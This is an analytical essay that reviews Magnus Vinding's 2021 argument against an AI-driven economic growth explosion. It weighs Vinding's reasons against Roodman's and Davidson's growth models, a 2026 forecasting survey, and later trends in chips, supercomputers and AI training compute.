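# Magnus Vinding's "Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion"

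## What did Vinding argue, and whom was he answering?

Magnus Vinding published the short essay *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* on his blog on 7 June 2021. The world economy has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1900, and some forecasters expect AI or a similar technology to raise that rate by orders of magnitude. Vinding listed his reasons for thinking that such a growth explosion is not the most likely future.

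Vinding writes mostly about ethics. In 2020 he co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, which aims to reduce severe suffering in all sentient beings, and he left in 2026 to do independent research. His degree is in mathematics rather than economics, and nearly all the evidence in the essay comes from other people's work.

### Growth rates and doublings

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. If GWP starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, it is 103 after one year and 106.09 after two, because the second year's 3% applies to a larger total. It reaches 200 after about 23 years and 400 after about 47. This growth is exponential, which means that the percentage rate stays the same and so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

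In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises as the economy gets larger. Suppose an economy grows by 1% a year while its size is between 100 and 200, by 2% between 200 and 400, and by 4% between 400 and 800. The doublings then take about 70, 35 and 17 years. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into about 140 years, so the economy would reach infinite size by then. No real economy can do that, but growth over the past ten thousand years did speed up in roughly this way, and the people Vinding was answering had based their forecasts on that history.

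### Why some people expected an explosion

The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into a few long periods of steady growth, with a jump in the growth rate between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back two million years. In his preferred fit, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years once farming dominated, and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming made growth about 246 times faster, and industry made it about 144 times faster again. Hanson asked what another jump of similar size would bring. A 144-fold jump would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to a little over two weeks, and a 246-fold jump would cut it to 1.3 weeks.

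Those figures look more exact than they are. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he explained the gap between 15 and 6.3 by saying that the world was in the middle of a slow transition to full industrial growth. He also fitted a second curve, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. On that curve the next doubling time could be from under three weeks to four years, and an economy that doubles in four years grows by only about 19% a year.

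Hanson kept to the faster end. In a 2008 magazine article, which Econlib (2008) excerpted, he wrote that growth might speed up by 60 to 250 times and that the economy would then double in a week to a month. (Dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months.) In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), he explained how this could happen. An "em" is a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that can do that person's work. If factories can make substitutes for human workers, labor stops being scarce, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines. He pointed to 3D printers that make about half of their own parts in three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. For the rest of the book, he assumed that the economy doubles every month.

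David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used a single growth curve instead of separate modes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a superexponential curve with random shocks to GWP since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, output goes to infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman called this an impossible future and took it as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might explode or collapse.

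### The five reasons

Vinding begins with the opinion of economists. He cites a review of long-range projections of income per person, which concluded that growth will most likely keep declining in most countries, and a similar report from the accounting firm PwC. He refers readers to Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* and Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* for the reasoning behind such forecasts. He presents Hanson as the outlier and quotes Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University. In a 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and the arguments for it "astoundingly weak".

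Vinding leaves out the argument behind those words, which matters more. Caplan objected that hundreds of bottlenecks hold back growth of this kind. He argued that zoning rules alone might be enough, and that natural resources and good locations are limited. If ems were bad at any crucial task, ordinary humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate. In a follow-up at Econlib (2016) he went further, writing that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month.

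Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that one could have used the same argument to prove that farming and industry would never speed growth up. Obstacles delayed both, and people eventually got past them. This is a good answer to the claim that bottlenecks rule out faster growth in general, but a weaker defense of monthly doubling. On Hanson's preferred curve, the industrial transition was due to reach only its midpoint in 2020, so people had generations to clear the obstacles. An economy that doubles every month would run into each new shortage within weeks. Neither economist named a bottleneck and measured how much it limits growth. Caplan's verdict therefore shows that Hanson's forecast is unusual among economists, which is about all Vinding uses it to show. Vinding says that the general opinion of economists is no decisive reason to reject an explosion.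 He argues that the people who expect one are the contrarians and should not treat the doubters as such.

The second reason is a slowdown in innovation. This part of the essay consists of a pair of graphs and references to two papers, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and one by Cowen and Ben Southwood on whether scientific progress is slowing.

Vinding gave computing more space because most people would look there for the source of an explosion. He noted that Gordon and Cowen both credit information technology with much of the growth of recent decades. That technology has relied on Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which he expected to end "within the next few years" for physical reasons. He thought it quite unclear whether another kind of hardware would take over from silicon. He also did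 not expect software to make up for the lost hardware progress, because progress in software had so far depended largely on progress in hardware.

His fourth reason is that the slowdown he had just predicted has already appeared in supercomputer performance. The performance of the world's 500th fastest supercomputer grew exponentially from the early 1990s until 2010, then fell behind that trend. The performance of the fastest machine and the combined performance of all 500 fell behind their own trends from about 2013. By 2021, the 500 together were slower than the fastest machine alone would have been if its 1993 to 2013 trend had held.

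The last reason concerns physical limits. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of the energy they receive into useful work, and the best solar panels convert more than 40% of the sunlight they receive. A device that is 90% efficient can improve by at most a ninth. Vinding concludes that many technologies cannot become orders of magnitude more efficient and that some can barely improve.

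Vinding's five reasons overlap, so they are fewer than five separate pieces of evidence. The supercomputer figures and the end of Moore's law both describe the same hardware trend, so a reader who rejects the claim about hardware is left without either reason. Gordon and Cowen expect slow growth partly because they think the easy inventions are behind us, a view that overlaps with the second and fifth reasons.

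### What the essay concludes

Vinding claims only that a growth explosion is not the most likely outcome. He gives no probability, so his claim is compatible with a 1% chance or a 40% chance. He gives no date either, although in the passage on economists he argues only against an "imminent" explosion and says that even Hanson did not expect one within the next couple of decades.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that predicting transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds. Vinding recommended his own essay in the discussion of that post, but was just as modest about it as before, describing it as mostly a list of reasons with links to sources rather than much of an argument. Karnofsky replied that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at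 perhaps 5 to 10%. His higher estimate came from evidence about AI itself. The two men therefore roughly agreed on what the trends imply, but disagreed about how much other evidence there was. Vinding has since cited the essay in his own work, including the 2024 edition of his book *Reflections on Intelligence*.

### Three objections

Vinding closes by answering three objections. The first is that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew exponentially from 2012 to 2018. He grants that this counts against him, but says that the growth seemed to have stopped after 2018 and had cost more than companies could sustain. The second is Roodman's model. Vinding replies that growth since 1980 has been well below what one would expect from the model, a mismatch Roodman himself had pointed out.

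The third objection, which Vinding calls a wager, concerns what people should do about an explosion rather than whether one will come. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 5%, and an hour spent preparing for it does 100 times as much good, if it comes, as an hour spent preparing for ordinary growth does if growth stays ordinary. Then the first hour is worth 5 units on average (0.05 × 100) and the second 0.95 (0.95 × 1). Someone who accepts these numbers should spend most of their time preparing for an explosion, even though it is unlikely.

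He first disputes the factor of 100. One reason to think that fast growth raises the stakes is that it could lead to value lock-in, in which the values dominant at a certain moment become permanent. Vinding answers that lock-in could also happen in a slowly growing world, and that such a world might be easier to influence for the better because people would have longer to learn what helps. In 2022 he added that near-term growth rates hardly affect the size of the long-run future. If a civilization eventually spreads through space at close to the speed of light, slow growth delays its departure by a few hundred or thousand years. That delay is tiny on such a scale, but the values the civilization carries matter a great deal.

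This weakens the wager but doesn't defeat it. Extra time also supports the wager, because if growth is slow, later generations can do much of the work, and effort today is less urgent. The stakes are a multiplier, so Vinding would have to bring the factor of 100 below 19 before ordinary growth deserved more of the effort in the example above.

His other answer is that the wager, even if sound, has no bearing on the forecast. In the example, the chance of an explosion is 5% both before and after anyone considers the stakes. Buying fire insurance does not make a homeowner believe that the house will burn down. This logic is plainly right, and a careful defender of the wager would agree. But people who spend years preparing for one scenario can gradually come to think of it as likely. Vinding returned to that danger in 2022, warning that people who have already decided which future matters most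 may lose the motivation to find out which is most probable.

### How fast is an explosion?

Vinding's essay appeared before Tom Davidson's reports on explosive growth, so it can't be a reply to them, though readers can easily take it for one. Open Philanthropy published Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, ten days after the essay. That report summarizes a much longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which followed on 25 June. Vinding discussed Davidson's work only in 2022, when he stressed that Davidson's threshold was much milder than the growth Hanson had in mind.

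Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of 30% a year. In Vinding's example, the economy doubles every two months, so after a year it is 64 times as large, which is growth of 6,300%.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 | Rough average since 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 | Threshold in Davidson |
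| 100% | 1 year | About 1,000 | A rate the world will never reach, according to Caplan |
| 6,300% | 2 months | About 10^18 | Vinding's comparison of 2022 |
| About 410,000% | 1 month | About 10^36 | Hanson's assumption in *The Age of Em* |

One can consistently allow for the second row and dismiss the fourth. Growth of 30% a year is far beyond anything on record, but one can imagine the construction it would require. At 6,300% a year, the supply of anything the economy needs in proportion to its output, such as electricity or copper, would have to become 64 times as large within a year, and a single input that lagged would hold back the rest. Growth like that could not continue for long. Hanson himself expects the age of em to last only a year or two, and two years of monthly doublings would make the economy about 17 million times larger.

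Davidson's threshold of 30% growth is a borderline case of what Vinding doubted, because it is one order of magnitude above today's rate and Vinding's opening sentence refers to "orders", in the plural. Vinding's reasons still apply, since scarcer ideas and slower chips would make 30% harder to reach too. But Davidson gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10%, and gave a probability of at least 25% to the economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100. A person could accept both estimates and still agree with Vinding that an explosion is not the most likely outcome.

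## Does the record of economic growth point towards an explosion?

People who expect a growth explosion usually point to the last ten thousand years, over which the world economy grew faster as it became larger. Those who doubt it usually point to the period since the 1960s, in which the economy has become much larger but has grown more slowly.

### How Roodman's model works

The most careful attempt to turn the long history into a forecast is a statistical model. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes it informally as:

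growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + ε

Y is GWP, and s reflects how much of their output people reinvest and the return on that investment. δ covers depreciation, and ε stands for random shocks such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. The exponent B matters most. If B is zero, Y^B always equals 1, so the size of the economy has no effect on its growth rate and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster.

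Roodman put B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE. At that value, each doubling of GWP multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. An economy growing by 3% would grow by 4.4% after one doubling, 6.4% after two and 9.4% after three.

A larger economy can grow faster because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labor, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, people have four times as much to reinvest, so they add 4 units to each input instead of 1, raising each from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared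 with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

The random shocks reflect that history could have gone differently. In one of Roodman's first 20 simulated histories, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. He then ran 10,000 simulations, and actual GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

The ancient figures are very rough. The one for 10,000 BCE is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. But when Roodman multiplied or divided the oldest figures by about 2.7, and later ones by less, the median year of explosion moved only from 2047 to 2043 or 2050.

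Starting from actual GWP in 2019, the model gives a date of 2047 for the explosion, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. It puts the chance that no explosion ever comes at about 1 in 10^69. That absurdly small figure assumes the model is correct, so it doesn't show how confident anyone should be about the real economy.

Since output can't become infinite, Roodman looked for what the model leaves out. It assumes that inventions take effect instantly, though they take time to spread, and that people's saving and investment habits stay fixed, though these change with circumstances. It also leaves out the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up to a version of the model with several inputs, output still shot upwards but then collapsed. He concluded that the infinity indicates the direction of growth, not where it ends up. He thought AI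 the most plausible cause if output does soar.

### Where the model misses

Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted growth at 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. For each date, he fitted the model to earlier data only, simulated what came next, and noted the percentile of the simulations at which actual GWP fell. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, in no particular order. But those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th, and the four since 1990 were all low.

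Vinding based his objection on this chart. He observed that nearly all the results for 1600 to 1970 are high, that all those from 1980 onwards are low, and that they generally get lower over time. He took this as a strong sign that the world is not on the path the model describes. Roodman had already written that recent growth was "slower and steadier" than the model predicts, so the two agree about the chart but differ over what it means for the future. Roodman thought it hard to know whether the slowdown was permanent or "merely a century-scale pause".

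The chart alone can't settle that. The model also missed for about a century during the industrial revolution, when growth was faster than it predicted, and those misses eventually stopped. But a forecast has to start from the present, so the recent misses seriously weaken the model's forecasts. Davidson, who studied the model while preparing his own reports, found that its median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7%, when actual growth had been about 3% a year. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy and doesn't account for how fast the economy has grown recently.

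The forecast depends heavily on the current growth rate. Without shocks and depreciation, the number of years until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by (B × the current growth rate). That is 26 years at 7% growth, which roughly matches Roodman's date of 2047, and 61 years at 3%. Davidson made the correction more carefully by forcing the model to start from lower growth rates, and looked at when growth would reach 30% a year.

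| Growth rate in 2020 | Years to infinity, by the formula | Median year of 30% growth, according to Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the model as fitted) | 26 | 2043 |
| 3.5% (recent world growth) | 52 | About 2075 |
| 2% (recent growth in the richest economies) | 91 | 2110 or later |

Davidson warned that these corrections may go too far if recent decades were unusually slow. They also only delay the explosion, because growth still speeds up eventually as long as B stays at 0.55. A sceptic therefore needs a reason to think that larger economies no longer grow faster.

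### Three doublings without acceleration

Vinding offered such a reason in his discussion with Karnofsky in 2021, and developed it in 2022. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1960, while average growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Vinding searched the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output for an earlier period in which output doubled three times and growth was slower at the end than at the start, and found none. For example, output also doubled about three times between 600 BCE and 1715, but growth was faster at the end.

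This is a better argument than the one from the percentile chart. In Roodman's model, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, however few years that takes. With B at 0.55, an eightfold increase in size, or three doublings, multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.65, or about 3.1. An economy that grew by 5% a year in the 1960s should now be growing by about 16%, but the actual rate is about a fifth of that.

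That comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the 1960s were an exceptionally good decade. Working backwards from the model's 7% for 2020 through three doublings gives growth of only about 2.2% in 1960. The world was actually growing at more than twice that rate. It now grows at less than half the model's rate, so the present shortfall is a factor of a little over two, rather than five. This is still a serious miss, because under the model the growth rate should have tripled, and it fell.

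The claim that the slowdown has no precedent is harder to assess. The three doublings before 1715 took 2,300 years, and the estimates for that period are often centuries apart. A sixty-year slump in growth in the Middle Ages would probably not show up in them. We therefore know that the world has never before gone through three doublings without growth speeding up, but not whether sixty years of slowing growth is new.

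Growth has also fallen since the 1960s partly because catch-up growth ended in countries such as Japan, which grew very fast while they adopted methods that richer countries already used. In the United States, which has long been near the technological frontier, Roodman reports that output per person has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Vinding has suggested that growth rates peaked in about 1960 and will fall roughly as they rose. The American figures give little support to such a steep decline, but they also show that growth at the frontier hardly sped up over two centuries.

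Karnofsky accepted the slowdown and called it important. He wrote that he would have argued very differently if there had been none. He denied only that it sets a "super-high burden of proof" for anyone who predicts an explosion on other grounds. For example, suppose the chance of an explosion based on economic trends alone is 10%, the top of his range, and someone then finds evidence about AI that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The chance rises to about 53%. If the starting chance were one in a million, the same evidence would raise it to only about one in 100,000.

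Vinding replied that his reasons did amount to "a fairly high burden of proof", mainly because of trends in computer hardware. But Karnofsky had conceded a good deal about the growth record itself, since his case no longer required history to point towards an explosion, only to be consistent with one.

### Did smaller families end the acceleration?

An earlier forecast like Roodman's has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to data on world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. But as Roodman notes, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

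Davidson thinks the same change explains why economic growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. Some of those children had new ideas, which raised output again. Davidson thinks this loop ended in about 1880 with the demographic transition, after which richer societies have fewer children. Output kept growing, but it no longer produced a larger population that could speed up growth further.

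Vinding's preferred models of the modern economy assume that each advance in technology takes more research than the one before. Steady growth then requires the number of researchers to keep growing. For the past century it did, so growth stayed roughly steady. If world population levels off, these models imply that growth will gradually slow, which is also what he expects.

The models' results are different if AI systems can do the work of people, because a society could then turn output into more workers again by building computers. Davidson therefore reads Roodman's model as a sign of what might happen once this loop is running, but thinks it is of little use for predicting when. The model assumes that the loop never stopped, so it can't predict when AI would restart it.

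Slower population growth explains only part of the recent economic slowdown. If growth in output fell from about 5% to 3% while population growth fell from about 2% to 1%, then growth in output per person fell from roughly 3% to 2%. Half of the decline in output growth comes directly from slower population growth, and the other half needs another explanation. Vinding made this point in reply to a reader who had raised the demographic transition. He argued that the number of innovations per person had also fallen, and that the world had used up some gains that it can make only once.

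Those facts are consistent with Davidson's account, which assumes that ideas get harder to find. If each advance takes more research, innovation per person should fall. Vinding adds that if each new worker contributes less and less, even a very large AI workforce might not cause an explosion. The historical record can't resolve this, because no society has ever been able to manufacture researchers.

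The last sixty years are strong evidence that growth will not explode while people do most of the work. Because of the demographic transition, they are much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines do most of it.

### What economists forecast

Long-run projections like the ones Vinding cited usually extend existing trends in population, investment and productivity. They are reasonable guides to what happens if those trends continue, but they provide little evidence about a technology that might disrupt those trends.

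Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the question much more directly in their survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts of US growth. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from the AI industry and 25 from policy research), 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

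The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year both from 2025 to 2029 and from 2045 to 2049. This is slightly optimistic by professional standards, as eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison put growth in the first period at about 2%.

The respondents also said what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

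| Group | Median forecast, 2025–2029 | With rapid AI progress, 2025–2029 | With rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 | Median 10th and 90th percentiles for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

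These answers support Vinding better than his own sources did. Even when told to assume that powerful AI would arrive, the median economist predicted growth below the roughly 4% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, so doubt about its arrival does not alone explain the low forecasts. Karger and colleagues also compared their results with a separate panel, whose median economist thought rapid progress twice as likely (20% against 10%). The median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both groups.

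The economists said that new technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would hold growth back. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey, several of them also noted that no developed economy had ever sustained growth above 10%.

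A minority of respondents expect much faster growth than the medians suggest. In the rapid-progress scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for 2045 to 2049, and a quarter thought there was at least a one in ten chance of growth of about 16% or higher. Such views were rarer among economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the same period and scenario, they found a 90% probability of growth below 8.4%. No group's median was close to 30%. However, the survey did not include a question about the probability of 30% growth, so its results can't be used to distinguish people who think explosive growth has a 2% chance from people who think it impossible.

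The survey has other limitations. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed it, or about 3%. Its questions covered the United States rather than the world. Respondents also saw a chart of past growth next to each question, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the forecasts towards the historical average.

More generally, forecasters who stay close to the recent trend are right in most decades but wrong when the trend breaks. In 1750, the record of every earlier century would have supported an economist's prediction of slow growth. The survey is still worth considering, but it is better evidence about the next few years than about the rest of the century.

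### Growth since the essay

According to the International Monetary Fund, world output grew by more than 6% in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic slump, and by between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2025. In Roodman's model, growth would have risen from 7% in 2020 to nearly 9% by 2025. So far, growth since Vinding wrote looks similar to growth in the decade before.

American growth was unremarkable too. According to Karger and colleagues, US GDP grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and productivity by about 1%. They also reviewed early studies of AI's economic effects and concluded that some groups of workers may already feel them, but that any effect on the economy as a whole is hard to tell apart from ordinary fluctuations.

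The lack of a clear effect shows that no explosion had begun by early 2026, but it counts only slightly against Davidson's account, which does not predict much acceleration until AI does a large share of the economy's work.

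## Has computing slowed down as the essay expected?

Davidson's account depends on machines taking over people's work, which requires computers to keep getting more powerful. Vinding doubted that they would, and the slowdown in hardware was one of his main reasons for not expecting a growth explosion.

Transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of a chip, is easy to confuse with three other quantities that can grow quickly while density hardly changes. Computing power per dollar depends on density and on the chip's design and price. The total stock of computing power also depends on how many chips people buy. Training compute, the number of operations used to train an AI model, depends on how many of those chips the developer uses and for how long.

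Many of the recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. The most useful page is its *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | What Vinding wrote | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Moore's law would end within a few years (2021), or by about 2025 (2022) | Still rising, but doubling about every four years on Nvidia's AI chips |
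| Computing power per dollar | Doubling every two years would be optimistic (2023 appendix) | Doubling every 1.7 years for AI chips since 2023 |
| Total stock of computing power | No good reason to expect an explosion in hardware | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5 times a year |
| Training compute of the largest models | Growth did not seem to have continued after 2018 | Growing five times a year since 2020 |

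### The end of Moore's law

Vinding argues that physics limits how densely transistors can be packed. A silicon transistor can't be smaller than an atom, and electrons start leaking through its thin barriers well before it gets that small. He expected progress to slow gradually as chips approached the limit. In 2022 he added that processor speeds, the cost of hard-drive storage and the number of calculations per unit of energy were all improving more slowly than before.

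Nvidia's chips show both this slowdown and a way around it. The A100, announced in 2020, has 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, but it joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the A100's. Doubling every two years would have raised the transistor count fourfold. It rose 3.8 times for the whole product but only about 1.9 times for each piece. Vinding was right that density would rise more slowly, but buyers care about what the whole product can do and what it costs.

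Vinding was too pessimistic about the cost of computing. In an appendix added to his 2022 essay in March 2023 and last updated in September 2024, he considered a projection that computing power per dollar would double every two to three years. He thought even two years was optimistic, because progress had been slower from 2010 to 2020 than in the years before. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Most of that gain came after the middle of 2024, when performance per dollar, which had been almost flat, roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Three years and one change of product are a weak basis for a long-run trend, but progress so far doesn't look like the slowdown he expected.

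A reader told Vinding in 2022 that conventional computing could in principle become about 100,000 times more efficient, and that reversible computing, which avoids most of the energy loss, could go much further. Vinding replied that he had meant the silicon chips of recent decades. Another kind of hardware might replace them, but he didn't think that possibility counted for much against the recent trends. He also cited the physicist Scott Aaronson's view that quantum computers would be only slightly better than ordinary ones at most tasks. Vinding and the reader agreed that physics allows far better computers, but it remains unclear whether engineers will find a practical way to build them.

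### Supercomputers and what the list leaves out

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of equations. In 2022 Vinding noted that the fastest machine was ten times slower than it would have been if the 1993 to 2013 trend had continued.

The list has not returned to that trend. In November 2026 the 500 machines together reached 19.57 exaflops, according to 翁's *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (2026). (One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The total a year earlier was 14.99 exaflops, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), so it grew by about 31%, compared with more than 80% a year in the two decades before 2013. One new machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, provided more than half of the increase in the first half of 2026, and in the second half the total rose by only 4.4%. The November list had 27 new systems, the fewest in its history according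 to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

But the list misses most of the computers that matter for AI. It covers only machines whose owners run the test and submit a result, and many companies don't. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, but it is not in the top ten. Microsoft's Eagle is the only machine there from a large cloud company. The list's own organizers have concluded that growth has moved to "AI factories".

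The test also requires very precise arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, while AI developers mostly use shorter numbers that chips can process much faster. On a second test that allows shorter numbers, TOP500 reports that a SoftBank machine ran 24 times as fast as on the main one. If every machine on the list gained as much, the total would be almost 480 exaflops. The world's AI chips, which 翁 puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's figures, have a theoretical peak of about 15,000 exaflops in short-number arithmetic. Chips rarely run at more than half their peak, but even so the AI chips have at least ten times the computing power of the whole list.

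None of this explains why the list fell behind in 2013, when AI clusters were tiny. Vinding found a real slowdown in the machines that governments and universities buy, but that slowdown has since become a poor guide to how much computing power the world has.

### Training compute and its cost

Vinding's claim that training compute had stopped growing after 2018 is the clearest mistake in the essay. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). The largest models of recent years have used about 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2020.

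Vinding had some reason for his claim. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. Fivefold annual growth is slower than that, but whether growth has slowed depends on which models one counts. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which covers a much wider set, shows compute growing by an average factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. By 2023 Vinding had changed his claim to the more defensible one that growth had gradually slowed since about 2018.

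Estimates of training compute for recent models are uncertain because companies rarely publish the figures. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If such estimates are too high, training compute has grown by less than fivefold a year, but it clearly kept growing after 2018.

Vinding also argued that nobody could keep paying for such growth. As evidence, he cited DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, which lost $154 million in 2016, $341 million in 2017 and $572 million in 2018. Companies now invest almost $1 trillion a year in AI, according to Epoch AI, more than 1,700 times DeepMind's loss in 2018. The comparison is a little unfair, since an investment, unlike a loss, buys equipment that may earn revenue for years. Still, DeepMind's losses showed only that one laboratory spent more than it earned, which was little evidence of how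 much the industry could afford.

The worry about cost makes more sense at today's scale. The cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a leading model costs $100 million to train, one trained five years later would cost more than $50 billion.

Two other limits are closer. One is the length of training runs, which developers have increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that leading developers will reach that length by around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so developers will then have to find another source of growth or accept a slower rate.

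The other limit is the total supply of chips. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold. Training compute can't outpace chip supply forever, because a training run can't use more chips than exist. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of it. Once that share is large, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

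### Does software follow hardware?

Vinding's claim that software depends on hardware is a second defense of the essay. In 2022 he wrote that the two had moved "in lockstep".

One can test this for AI by measuring algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the scores of many models on many tests onto a single scale, so they could compare models that had no tests in common. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about six each year. Their estimate is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

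Software improved about sixfold a year, while the performance chips gave for the same money grew by about 50% a year and transistor density grew by less. A slowdown in chips doesn't have to slow software down.

But one version of Vinding's claim still holds, in which progress in software depends on how much computing power researchers have, regardless of transistor density. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas and keeping those that work, and each trial uses computing power. Some improvements show up only in large models, so testing them takes a lot of it.

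The evidence so far doesn't show how strong this dependence is, because researchers' computing power grew very fast in the same years as their algorithms improved. If the supply of chips starts to grow more slowly, we will find out whether software progress slows too, as Vinding predicted, or whether researchers (and AI systems that do research) keep finding improvements with the computers they have.

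### The forecasts of 2023

In the appendix, Vinding predicted that the capabilities of large AI models would probably grow more slowly, in relative terms, within a few years, and gave three reasons.

He took the first from Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser's *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022). They extended the average growth in training compute since about 2012 and found that by 2026 the largest model would cost more to train than US GDP. In 2026, all the world's investment in AI equals about 3% of US GDP. Growth did have to slow from its earlier pace, as they argued. But when Vinding wrote his essay, he knew it had already slowed, and he described their curve as an exercise in extending an old average. Their result therefore gave little reason to expect a further slowdown.

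The second reason was the "memory wall", where processors sit idle because data does not reach them fast enough. Vinding cited figures showing that the compute used by large language models had grown 750-fold every two years, while the capacity and speed of memory had grown only 1.4 to 2 times. The gap is real, but 750-fold was the pace of a short boom. Epoch AI's figure of fivefold a year comes to 25-fold every two years. Developers have coped by spreading each model over thousands of chips, stacking memory next to the processor and using shorter numbers, which take up less space. These measures add to the cost, but models have kept growing.

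Training data was the third. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text "likely before 2026". In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Vinding had allowed that AI might generate useful data itself. Something like this happened from late 2024, when developers trained "reasoning" models by having them attempt problems in mathematics and programming and rewarding correct answers. This training needs problems whose answers a computer can check, but much less new human writing.

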